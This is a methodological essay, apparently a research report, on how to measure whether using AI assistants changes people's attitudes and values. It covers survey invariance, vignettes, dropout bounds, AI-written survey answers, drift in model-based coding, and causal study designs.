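When one question drifts, researchers can keep the scale by letting that question's intercept or loading differ between waves or groups and relying on the remaining questions, known as anchor items. This is called partial invariance. In the sugar-tax example, letting the fairness question's intercept change gives the correct estimate of 0.10.

A common rule is that two anchor items, questions that keep their meaning between surveys, are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues report mixed findings on this. Partial invariance, where only some questions meet that standard, gave unreliable comparisons in a few studies but was sufficient under a range of conditions in a detailed set of simulations from 2019. The rule also depends on researchers correctly identifying the anchor items. If two of four questions rise by 0.10 and the other two by 0.50, researchers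 can't tell from the averages alone which pair to trust.

It is therefore better to choose the anchors by their content, before the study begins. "I would vote for this tax in a referendum" is a good candidate because it leaves little room for reinterpretation. A question containing "fair", "freedom" or "harm" is a poor one because people might well discuss the meaning of those words with an assistant. Researchers should report whether their results change a lot when they use different anchors.

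Newer statistical methods allow the meaning of every question to drift a little. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that one of these, Bayesian approximate invariance, works best when there are many small differences that cancel out, and they advise caution when the differences are large or systematic. An assistant that explained fairness the same way to every user would cause systematic differences, so this method is a poor safeguard against the drift that matters most here.

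Some drift can also be prevented. For example, a question about the sugar tax can specify whether shoppers or manufacturers would pay it. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that explicitly worded points on the answer scale helped reduce response shift. The answer option "I would sign a petition for it" leaves less room for respondents to change their standard than "strongly support" does.

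### Asking people to rate their earlier view again

Howard's remedy was to ask people after the course to rate how dogmatic they had been before it, so that they would judge both their past and present selves by their new standard. Researchers call this a retrospective pretest or then-test.

Nimon and Allen report that in a repeat of the Air Force study, one group rated their dogmatism before and after the course and showed no change. A second group rated both their past and present dogmatism after the course, and 71 per cent of them reported having become less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of their present dogmatism did not differ significantly, so the contrast came from the ratings of their dogmatism before the course.

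That alone doesn't show which version was right, since people who have just finished a course may want to believe it helped. Howard's third study is better evidence. The team randomly assigned women to a control group or to groups that encouraged assertiveness and similar skills, and recorded how they responded to eight taped situations before and after. Changes in these responses correlated more highly with the women's self-reported change when it was measured from their re-rated baseline than when it was measured from their original ratings. In the fifth study, students on a course in helping skills could recall their original ratings almost exactly but still gave different ones when asked to judge their earlier selves again, so the difference wasn't simply due to forgetting.

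But accurate recall of an old rating doesn't rule out a biased judgement of the past. Vanier and colleagues describe the theory that people estimate their past position by starting from their present one and adjusting for how much they think they have changed. People who expect a course to have improved them would therefore rate their earlier selves too low, which exaggerates the benefit.

In a study of AI use, the bias would probably run the other way. Few people expect a chatbot to have changed their political views. Someone who moved from 4 to 6 on the sugar tax may assume they always held their current view and rate their January position as 6. On Howard's reasoning, this would mean that only the scale had moved. But researchers would get the same result if the attitude had changed and the person hadn't noticed, so re-rating attitudes could erase the effect that the study is meant to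 measure.

Re-rating can also change how people answer the rest of the survey. In *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989), an experiment with 37 hospital employees found that rating themselves before a course clearly affected their later ratings of both the present and the past. If researchers use re-rating at all, they should ask for it only at the end of the last wave and treat the results as clues. A large gap between people's original and re-rated answers to a question is a good reason to ask how they understood the question.

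### Vignettes and follow-up questions

Anchoring vignettes don't rely on memory. At each wave, respondents read the same short description of an invented person and rate that person on the survey's scale. An item might read, "Maria thinks a sugar tax would reduce obesity, but worries about what it would cost poorer families. She would vote for it if the money went to schools. How strongly does Maria support the tax?" Maria's view can't change, so if its ratings change, the respondents must be judging differently.

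Suppose users rate Maria at 5.0 in January and 4.6 in June, while the control group rates her at 5.0 both times. Users now seem to require more enthusiasm before they call someone a supporter. If they judge themselves by the same standard, their own June answers are about 0.4 points too low, and the study underestimates how far their support has risen.

That correction is rough. People may judge themselves more leniently than they judge Maria. One vignette also can't show whether the whole scale has moved or only part of it, so a study needs several vignettes at different levels of support. The assistant may also have changed what users infer from the description. Someone who has learned a lot about the tax's effect on poorer families may take Maria's worry more seriously and rate her support lower, even if their standard for what counts as support hasn't changed. Sébille and colleagues'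 review of methods for health research lists vignettes as a way to detect response shift but not to adjust for it.

Unlike invariance tests, vignettes work with a single question. Frantzi and colleagues, for example, asked only one question about feminism, so an invariance test would have no other questions to compare it with. Web probing, a simpler technique, also works with a single question. Researchers ask people to describe in their own words what they had in mind when they answered. If 30 per cent of users mention health benefits when explaining their answer on fairness, compared with 12 per cent of the control group, the two groups probably interpret the question somewhat differently.

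Probing is also the best available way to tell whether a person has reinterpreted a word or formed a new belief. Someone who writes "I used to think fair meant paying the same share of income" has reinterpreted "fair", while someone who writes "I didn't know the money would go to school meals" has learned something about the tax. These explanations are imperfect evidence because people don't always know why they answered as they did. Whoever classifies the explanations should not know which group each person was in. Explaining an answer may also affect later ones, so it makes sense to probe only a random subset of people, after they have answered the main questions.

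### When a changed meaning is the effect

All these methods treat a change in meaning as a fault to remove, but researchers studying values may want to find such changes. If months of conversation with an assistant lead people to think of fairness in terms of outcomes rather than equal treatment, that is arguably a deeper influence than any change in their support for a sugar tax.

Researchers in other fields have recognised this. Bedeian and colleagues wrote that a before-and-after comparison is virtually meaningless if respondents redefine what is being measured, unless the intervention was meant to cause that redefinition. Verdam and colleagues note that response shift can be a benefit of therapy, for example when a patient stops interpreting every setback as a disaster.

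The standard terminology fits studies of values poorly. Sprangers and Schwartz defined reprioritisation as a change in the respondent's values, which is a nuisance when measuring quality of life. On Shalom Schwartz's values questionnaire, though, a change in how people rank achievement against security is the outcome. Bedeian and colleagues proposed detecting recalibration by asking people to rate how things ideally should be as well as how they are. They reasoned that any change in the ideal ratings must reflect a new scale or a new understanding, because an ideal can't undergo real change in their sense. In a study of whether AI changes what people want, that assumption would rule out the effect being measured.

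A change in how important one value is relative to others is therefore a result, but a change in what a single value means to people can distort the ranking. For example, a user might have always thought that caring for friends means solving their problems for them, then decide after many conversations with an AI that it means letting friends make their own decisions. The user might rate caring as 5 out of 6 both times, so average scores would show no change, even though the user now treats friends quite differently. Another user might rate caring higher only because the new definition is easier to live up to.

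The objection is right that a change in meaning is worth studying, but an average that mixes it with a change in attitude is still hard to interpret. If half of a 0.20-point rise comes from attitude and half from new meaning, neither effect is 0.20 points. Researchers can instead treat the change in meaning as a separate outcome, decide in advance which questions they expect it to affect, and compare users with the control group on the intercepts, the loadings and people's own explanations. They can then test whether the assistant changed what its users mean by fairness separately from whether it made them more favourable to the tax, since either could be true without the other.

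## Keeping the survey and its respondents comparable over time

Scores can also shift for reasons unrelated to how people understand the questions. Between January and June, researchers may reword a question, some participants may drop out, and others may let a chatbot answer for them.

### When the survey itself changes

People's answers depend on a question's wording, the questions before it, the answer scale, and whether they speak to an interviewer or fill in a form alone. The safest policy is to change none of these during a study.

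Researchers sometimes have to change how they conduct a survey. The General Social Survey relied mainly on face-to-face interviews from 1972 to 2018, moved to the web in 2021 because of the pandemic, and has mixed the two since 2022. NORC, which runs the survey, now advises researchers to warn readers that apparent changes in opinion in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may come from the new methods.

Researchers can measure the size of such a break with a split-sample overlap, in which they randomly give half the participants the old version and half the new one in the wave when the change happens. Suppose support for the sugar tax averaged 4.2 in January, when everyone spoke to an interviewer. In June it averages 4.5 among people who speak to an interviewer and 4.3 among people who answer on the web. The web form lowers answers by 0.2 points, so support rose by 0.3. A study that moved everyone to the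 web would have reported a rise of 0.1.

Estimating the mode effect precisely from an overlap takes a large sample. If answers have an SD of 1.5 points and each half contains 500 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 0.19 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.05 points would take about 6,900 people in each half.

The two halves of the sample also have to answer entirely in different modes. The European Social Survey (2024) achieved this in Finland and Great Britain by randomly assigning part of each sample to face-to-face interviews and the rest to a form they completed themselves. The General Social Survey's 2022 experiment was less direct, offering one group an interview first and a web form second, and the other group the reverse. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* reports equivalent estimates from the two sequences, but some people in each group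 answered each way. If 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other answered face to face, a mode effect of 0.20 points would appear as a difference of only 0.08 points between the groups.

In an experiment, the effect of changing the survey mostly cancels out if users and the control group both get the new version. But asking users about their assistant before the attitude questions is an easy mistake that biases the comparison, because only users then answer with AI on their minds. Questions about the assistant therefore belong at the end.

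### When answering changes the respondent

Taking part in earlier waves of a survey can change how people answer later ones, an effect researchers call panel conditioning. For example, someone who has never thought about a sugar tax may form a view because they were asked about it. NORC notes that panel conditioning can make answers more accurate, because people have had time to think, or less accurate, because the survey has changed the attitude being measured.

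The effects of panel conditioning seem to be small. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) concluded that conditioning adds no significant error to panel estimates. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, found a small but non-negligible rise in socially desirable answers across 13 questions in an Australian panel. They had reason to expect a fall, since people might become franker as they get used to a survey. Even a small conditioning effect could matter when measuring the effects of AI use, because those may be small too.

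To detect conditioning, researchers can ask a fresh sample from the same population the June questions. If the panel averages 4.4 and the fresh sample 4.3, answering the earlier waves may have raised the panel's average by 0.1 points. But the panel has also lost members since January, and those who stayed may have supported the tax more from the start. A better comparison group is people recruited in January but randomly chosen to wait until June for their first survey, though some of them will drop out too.

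Comparing users with a control group that answers the same survey waves removes any conditioning that affects both groups equally, but not conditioning that works through the assistant. For example, a user who is asked about sugar taxes in January may ask the assistant about them that evening and change their mind in a way they wouldn't have outside the study.

Researchers can measure how much the January questions alter the assistant's effect by asking a random half of each group about the tax in both January and June, and the other half only in June. If the assistant raises support by 0.12 points in the first half and 0.05 in the second, the January questions account for 0.07 points of the effect in the first half. With 1,000 people in each of the four subgroups, the confidence interval for that gap extends 0.19 points either side, so only a very large study could measure it.

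In ordinary survey experiments, asking the outcome question before the treatment seems to do little harm. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six classic political science experiments with 13,163 American adults, varying whether people answered that question only afterwards or both before and after. As the title indicates, they favour asking twice in most cases. This somewhat weakens Frantzi and colleagues' worry about early questions, but participants in a short experiment don't have five months to consult an assistant about the question.

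Reminding people of their previous answers is riskier. Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014), in *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures of Change*, tested reminders in a Dutch panel with questions about income. They found some risk to data quality when people heard their old answer before giving a new one, but not when the reminder came afterwards. A reminder might help someone recall the correct figure for their income, but with attitudes it would mainly encourage people to repeat their earlier answers.

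### When people drop out

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but researchers can only compare the people who are still answering at the end. Suppose an assistant has no effect. In each group of 1,000, half the people oppose the tax and rate it 3, and half support it and rate it 5, so both groups average 4.0. At follow-up, 400 supporters and 400 opponents answer in the control group. In the assistant group, 400 supporters answer but only 300 opponents do, perhaps because the opponents also disliked the assistant. The control group still averages 4.0 but the assistant group now averages 4.14, so researchers would measure a false effect of 0.14 points.

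Researchers rarely know who left or why, but they can calculate how much the unequal dropout could have biased the result. The economist David Lee published the usual method in 2009. Here, 80 per cent of the control group and 70 per cent of the assistant group answered. So 10 of every 80 control participants who answered, or 12.5 per cent, would have dropped out if they had been given the assistant.

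Nobody can tell which answers are theirs, so the analyst tries both extremes. Removing the highest 12.5 per cent of the control group's answers gives one limit for the effect, and removing the lowest 12.5 per cent gives the other. If the answers follow a bell curve, each cut moves the control group's average by:

φ(1.15) / 0.875 = 0.206 / 0.875 = 0.24 SD

Here 1.15 is the cut-off's distance from the average in SDs, and φ(1.15) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. If the estimated effect is 0.10 SD, the true effect could therefore be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.34 SD, before allowing for sampling error. For comparison, GPT-4o's historical accounts moved readers by 0.14 SD, and persuasive chatbots raised support for petitions by 0.15 SD.

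The limits shrink quickly as the gap between the groups closes. The table assumes that 80 per cent of the fuller group answers.

| Share answering in the other group | Share of the fuller group to trim | Largest possible shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.25% | 0.03 SD |
| 78% | 2.5% | 0.06 SD |
| 75% | 6.25% | 0.13 SD |
| 70% | 12.5% | 0.24 SD |

Baseline answers help a little. If they correlate at 0.60 with follow-up answers and dropout is equally common at every baseline level, trimming people separately at each level reduces the largest shift from 0.24 to 0.19 SD.

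The method assumes that any effect the assistant has on dropout is in the same direction for everyone. If the assistant drives away opponents of the tax and keeps supporters who would otherwise have left, the two groups can lose equal numbers but end up with different mixes of opinion. With 400 supporters and 300 opponents left in the assistant group, and 300 supporters and 400 opponents left in the control group, the averages are 4.14 and 3.86. This creates a false effect of 0.29 points, yet the method would trim nobody. Without the assumption, researchers have to allow for the possibility that every missing person would have answered 1 or 7. With follow-up of 80 and 70 per cent, the range of possible effects is 3 points wide, too wide to be useful.

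Preventing dropout is therefore better than correcting for it later. Researchers should pay both groups the same for each survey, put equal effort into following up with them, and keep surveying people who have stopped using the assistant.

### When a chatbot writes the answers

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often participants use AI to help with their answers. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of the studies they had completed on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. About 68 per cent had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they had used it for only 1 per cent of their 712,930 submissions, and 5 per cent of the people accounted for 64 per cent of the AI-assisted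 submissions.

Earlier estimates ranged from 0 to 35 per cent, partly because some researchers had studied tasks that invite AI use. The 1 per cent figure may be too low, because about three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots, and the researchers didn't have those records. People also got help with more than written answers. Just over half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other exact answers, and 55 per cent involved help with something subjective, such as an attitude.

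The share of survey participants flagged for using AI can depend heavily on where researchers recruit them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific for using AI and 84 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The share of fully automated responses also varies by where respondents are recruited. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that a chatbot could complete surveys convincingly,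 objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

A long panel has some protection against automated respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a credible identity on a platform that tracks its members' behaviour and devices. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the point is reasonable. A long panel does not protect against a real participant who passes a few questions to a chatbot.

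Detection of AI-written survey answers works well only against careless use. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors often recognised answers that a model wrote from the question alone, but did little better than chance when a model imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Their method, which looks for patterns across a person's written answers, caught 28 per cent of these imitations while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of humans. In a survey of 1,000 people with 10 such imitations, it would catch about three and wrongly flag about 50 real people.

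Other screening methods have similar problems. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three of them on a survey of 11,114 Americans and found that none reliably solved the problem of bogus respondents. Matching people to voter records increased error because it removed genuine respondents.

### Why this is worse in a study of AI use

AI-written survey answers are a problem in every group in most research, but in a study of AI assistants they may be much more common in one group, because the researchers gave its members an assistant. The study would then record the model's answers as the users' own opinions.

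Suppose 6 per cent of users and 1 per cent of the control group let a chatbot answer the sugar-tax question. Their own answers would average 4, but the chatbot answers 6. This raises the users' average by 0.12 points and the control group's by 0.02, creating a false effect of 0.10 points, nearly as large as a real effect of 0.10 SD.

The false effect is hard to recognise because it looks like the expected result, with users moving toward the model's position. It also vanishes when people lose access to the assistant, so researchers could mistake it for real influence that faded. The survey could also show false polarisation. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that AI-generated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. If people tell a chatbot about themselves before it answers for them, its answers may exaggerate those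 differences too.

At the rates that Sehgal and colleagues observed, the bias would be small. The odds that a respondent had AI help with the survey roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. If being given an assistant doubled the rate of AI help from 1 to 2 per cent, the false effect in the example would be only 0.02 points. But the rate could be far higher among people whom researchers have asked to use an assistant every day, since they may reasonably assume that they are meant to use it for the survey too.

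Researchers should at least tell respondents that they aren't allowed to use AI to answer the survey. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI, none appeared to use it, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. If the researchers supply the assistant, they can also get permission to search its logs for the survey's questions, though this won't show whether respondents used other chatbots.

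Researchers can run a stronger check by interviewing a random fifth of each group by video or in person, where it is difficult to consult a chatbot unnoticed. If web answers are 0.15 points higher than interview answers among users and 0.05 points higher in the control group, the shared 0.05 is probably an ordinary mode effect. The extra 0.10 among users suggests that a chatbot wrote some of their answers.

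Deleting everyone who seems to have used AI is a poor solution because it creates another form of unequal dropout. Removing 6 per cent of users and 1 per cent of the control group could move the estimate by up to 0.11 SD in either direction, even if nobody else was missing. It is better to question those people again in an interview, or report the results with and without them.

### When a new model sorts the answers

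Researchers also use language models to sort written answers into categories. For example, a model might mark which of people's explanations for why they think the sugar tax is fair mention health. Recent models do this well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. Apart from an older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

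Even so, replacing one good model with another can change the results. Suppose 30 per cent of people mention health in both January and June. The January model detects 80 per cent of these mentions and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other answers as mentioning health, so the measured share is 27.5 per cent. By June the company has released a new version, which detects 95 per cent and wrongly marks 10 per cent, so the measured share is 35.5 per cent. The new version is better at finding mentions of health, but the switch has produced a rise of 8 points when the true share did not change. This is instrument drift, the same problem that rewording the question could cause.

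The differences can be much larger when the task calls for more judgement. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models used the same instructions to rate how exposed jobs are to AI. Their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and some conclusions about the labour market depended on which model did the rating. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* that small changes to the instructions can also make coding inconsistent.

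A control group removes the false rise, since both groups' June answers go through the same model. But the model can still distort the measured size of a real effect. A true difference of 10 points between users and the control group would appear as 7.5 points with the January model and 8.5 with the June one, so an unchanged effect would seem to have grown.

The remedy is to keep the original answers and recode every wave at the end, using one fixed version of a model and the same instructions. A model that runs on the researchers' own computers is the safest choice because, as *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) points out, companies may change or withdraw the models they host. Even a fixed version may perform differently at different times. In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, one version of GPT-4o answered the same physics question every three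 hours for about three months, and regular cycles accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in its scores. Researchers should therefore mix the waves and groups together in random order before coding, so that periods of better or worse performance don't coincide with any one wave.

If results are due before the last wave, researchers can set aside a fixed sample of answers and recode it whenever the coding model changes, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends. A drop in agreement with human coders on that sample suggests that the model's coding has drifted.

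Human coders should also read a random sample from each wave and group, without knowing which is which. Their codes can correct the model's total:

corrected share = model's share of all answers + (human share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose the June model marks 35.5 per cent of 2,000 answers. In a random 400 of them, it marks 35 per cent and the human coders mark 30 per cent. Subtracting the 5-point difference gives a corrected share of 30.5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 4.5 points from the human codes alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes more elaborate corrections based on the same principle. They stay valid even when the model's errors are systematic, provided that the researchers chose the human-coded answers with known probabilities.

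## Showing that AI use caused the change

Even when researchers accurately measure a lasting change among an assistant's users, the assistant may not have caused it. Whether researchers can tell depends on how those people came to be users. The table lists four study designs, starting with the one that requires the fewest assumptions.

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
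| Randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant | Does this feature of the assistant change attitudes? | Misses any effect that the versions share |
| Randomly offer access or encouragement | What does AI use do to people who use it because of the offer? | Some people ignore the offer, and others use AI anyway |
| Randomly ask users to stop | Which effects of AI use go away when people stop? | Misses any effect that remains after people stop |
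| Follow people who choose for themselves | Do people's attitudes change along with their use? | Something else may change both |

The first design gives the most trustworthy answer, but to the narrowest question. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. For one group, the model kept no record of earlier sessions. For another, it received summaries of those sessions, and for a third, it received a summary of a personal questionnaire. Everyone talked to a model, so the groups differed only in how much information the model had about them.

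How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But nobody spent the five days without a model, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated use from that of answering the same questions every day.

A study of attitudes would have the same problem. Suppose two versions of an assistant both raise support for a sugar tax by 0.10 SD, and a more flattering style adds 0.02 SD to one of them. Comparing the two versions would reveal only the 0.02 SD difference. Hewitt and colleagues found that models from six companies had much the same effects, so the effect the versions share could well be larger than the difference between them. Measuring that shared effect requires a comparison with something other than an assistant.

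### What to compare AI use with

People who have never used AI are now scarce in the places where researchers usually recruit. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, recruited through Prolific, in which 92.7 per cent had used a chatbot. Researchers would have to screen about 14,000 people from such a pool to find 1,000 who had never used one.

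Non-users are easier to find in the general population, but they differ from users in many ways. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults don't use chatbots, including roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. Six in ten non-users give lack of interest as a major reason, and only 5 per cent think they are highly likely to start within a year. Many non-users also read AI-written text, since six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results.

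A better comparison is with whatever people would otherwise use for the same purpose, which for political questions is often a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk et al., 2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Before and after their research, participants rated true and false statements on all four topics, along with their own political views.

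The table gives the results in the units of the statistical model, with 95 per cent intervals. The first column of numbers compares topics that people researched with topics they didn't.

| Outcome | Effect of doing research | Difference between chatbot and search |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true statements over false ones | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Agreement with progressive views over conservative ones | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |

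Doing research moved people's political views in a progressive direction by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. Without the search group, researchers might have attributed the whole shift to the chatbots.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the two tools are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To rule out larger differences, their interval would have to fit inside that range. Their interval for beliefs is much wider and contains the whole range, yet they count this in favour of equivalence. For political views, the top of the interval is 0.16, about 70 per cent of the effect of doing research.

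The models are also old now, and each person did only two short pieces of research. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines have since added AI features, so repeating the experiment would partly compare AI with AI. Researchers could isolate the effect of AI text by giving the control group a search engine without AI summaries, or measure what difference a chatbot makes to people today by giving that group an ordinary search engine.

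### Encouraging people to use an assistant

In a short experiment, researchers can control who uses AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports on 211 undergraduates who attended two supervised sessions about a week apart, with AI allowed for one group and forbidden for the other. In the first session, about 70 per cent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and almost nobody in the other group did. Researchers can't supervise people at home for five months, so longer studies have to encourage AI use instead, for example by offering a free subscription and weekly suggestions for using it.

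Suppose 85 per cent of the people who get this encouragement use an assistant, compared with 45 per cent of the others, and support for a sugar tax at follow-up is 0.04 SD higher in the encouraged group. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the averages of the randomly assigned groups regardless of who used an assistant.

The encouragement changed whether people used an assistant in only 40 per cent of cases. If it had no other influence on attitudes, those people account for the whole difference:

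effect on those whose use changed = intention-to-treat effect / difference in the share using AI

= 0.04 / (0.85 − 0.45) = 0.10 SD

The next table shows why this works.

| Type of person | Share | Uses AI if encouraged | Uses AI if not encouraged | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it anyway | 45% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Uses it only if encouraged | 40% | Yes | No | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 SD |
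| Won't use it either way | 15% | No | No | 0 |

Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, use the same formula for door-to-door campaigns, where many people never answer the door. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies both the effect and the margin of error by 2.5, so the study needs about six times as many people to be as precise as one in which everybody complies.

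The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Chance alone determined who got the encouragement.
- Encouragement raised AI use. Researchers can check this directly, and here the difference is large.
- Encouragement affected attitudes only through AI use. Suppose the weekly messages mention public health and raise everyone's support by 0.01 SD. The intention-to-treat effect becomes 0.05, and the formula gives 0.125 instead of 0.10.
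- Nobody used AI less because of the encouragement. Suppose the messages annoy 5 per cent of people into giving up AI, while 45 per cent start. The gap in use is still 40 points. But if AI raises support by 0.10 SD among those who start and by 0.30 among those who give up, the formula gives (0.45 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.075.
- One person's use didn't influence another participant, as it might if two of them shared a home.

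Some of these assumptions are easier to defend for AI use at work than at home. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which the Chinese company Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer service staff access to an AI assistant. Staff without access couldn't use it, so access could only increase use. But access might still have affected staff who ignored the assistant's suggestions.

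Treating AI use as yes-or-no can also bias the estimate, because encouragement may lead the 45 per cent who would use AI anyway to use it more. If that raises their support by 0.02 SD, it adds 0.009 SD to the intention-to-treat effect, and the estimate rises to about 0.12. Measuring hours or messages helps, as long as an extra hour or message has a similar effect on light and heavy users.

AI use by the control group can also distort the estimate. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment that would give two groups a particular assistant and deny it to a third group. It acknowledges that the third group might use other AI tools. If 45 per cent of them did, and the researchers counted only use of the study's own assistant, they would divide 0.04 by 0.85 and get an effect of 0.047 SD. If other assistants have the same effect, that is less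 than half the true figure. Researchers should therefore ask all participants about all the AI they use, including AI in search engines.

Even if every assumption holds, the 0.10 SD estimate applies only to people whom an offer would persuade to use AI. It may not hold for people who would use AI anyway, who probably include the heaviest users. The study should report the intention-to-treat effect first because it needs fewer assumptions.

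### Asking users to stop

Experiments can study people who already use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from other devices, but it couldn't detect the use of other chatbots on a phone. Among those who finished, 81 per cent of the 14-day group and 92 per cent of the one-day group complied fully.

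Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure political attitudes or values, but their method would work for those too. They argue that such experiments will become more necessary as non-users become rarer. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who rely on it most.

A stopping experiment can't detect a permanent effect, which is a more serious problem for research on preference drift. Suppose three years of AI use have raised people's support for a sugar tax by 0.30 SD, and 0.20 SD of that would remain if they never used AI again. When a random half of them stop, their support falls by at most 0.10 SD relative to the others. If the whole 0.30 SD were permanent, their support wouldn't fall at all, and the result would be the same as if AI had never had an effect. To measure the lasting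 effect, researchers also have to randomise who starts using AI.

People who stop using an assistant also replace it with something else, so stopping isn't simply the reverse of starting. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to AI. If their views on a tax had changed, those conversations could have been the cause as much as the absence of the assistant.

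At the follow-up two weeks later, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD, but the people who had abstained for 14 days reported that they were still using AI less than the others. Their reduced use might have been sustaining the effect, so the follow-up also wasn't a clean test of whether the effect would last.

### Following people who choose for themselves

Panels without random assignment can run for years and show how people use AI in ordinary life, but heavy users differ from other people before they start using it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 per cent of Americans under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older adults, so any attitude more common among the young will also be more common among users.

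People also choose when to stop using AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots by the second. Someone who makes new friends may feel better and lose interest in a chatbot, so a link between stopping and well-being wouldn't show that stopping helped.

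Comparing each person with themselves over time removes some of the differences between people. Suppose Anna uses an assistant for ten hours a week and rates a sugar tax at 5, while Ben uses it for one hour and rates the tax at 4. The one-point gap could reflect their ages or upbringing. But if Anna cuts down to five hours and still answers 5, her own answers show no sign that her use affects her view.

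This method removes the influence of anything that stays constant and has a constant effect, such as year of birth or childhood, but not the influence of things that change, such as a new job or a move to another city. It also leaves the direction of cause uncertain, because someone who becomes interested in food policy may then start asking an assistant about it.

A change within individuals can therefore be real but hard to explain. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that among 114 people surveyed three times over more than a year, positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Disappointing experiences with AI might have caused this fall, but so might news coverage. Negative attitudes also fell, from 3.45 to 3.17, so the participants may have become less inclined to agree with strong statements of either kind.

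### Which came first

To work out whether AI use changes attitudes or attitudes change AI use, psychologists often fit a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each variable from the previous values of both:

attitudeₜ = α₁ + β₁ × attitudeₜ₋₁ + γ₁ × useₜ₋₁ + error

useₜ = α₂ + β₂ × useₜ₋₁ + γ₂ × attitudeₜ₋₁ + error

A positive γ₁ and a γ₂ close to zero can wrongly suggest that AI use changes attitudes and not the reverse. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that this kind of error can occur when people have lasting differences. Controlling for a person's previous answer doesn't fully control for their settled position, because that answer also reflects temporary ups and downs.

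For example, suppose AI use and support for a sugar tax have no effect on each other. A settled personal level accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each, and the rest is independent fluctuation. The settled levels correlate at 0.50, perhaps because both are higher among younger people. Use and support then correlate at 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, within and between waves, while support in one wave correlates with support in the next at 0.60. If both variables have an SD of 1, the model gives:

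γ₁ = (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.13

With 1,000 people, this would be highly statistically significant, even though AI use has no effect at all.

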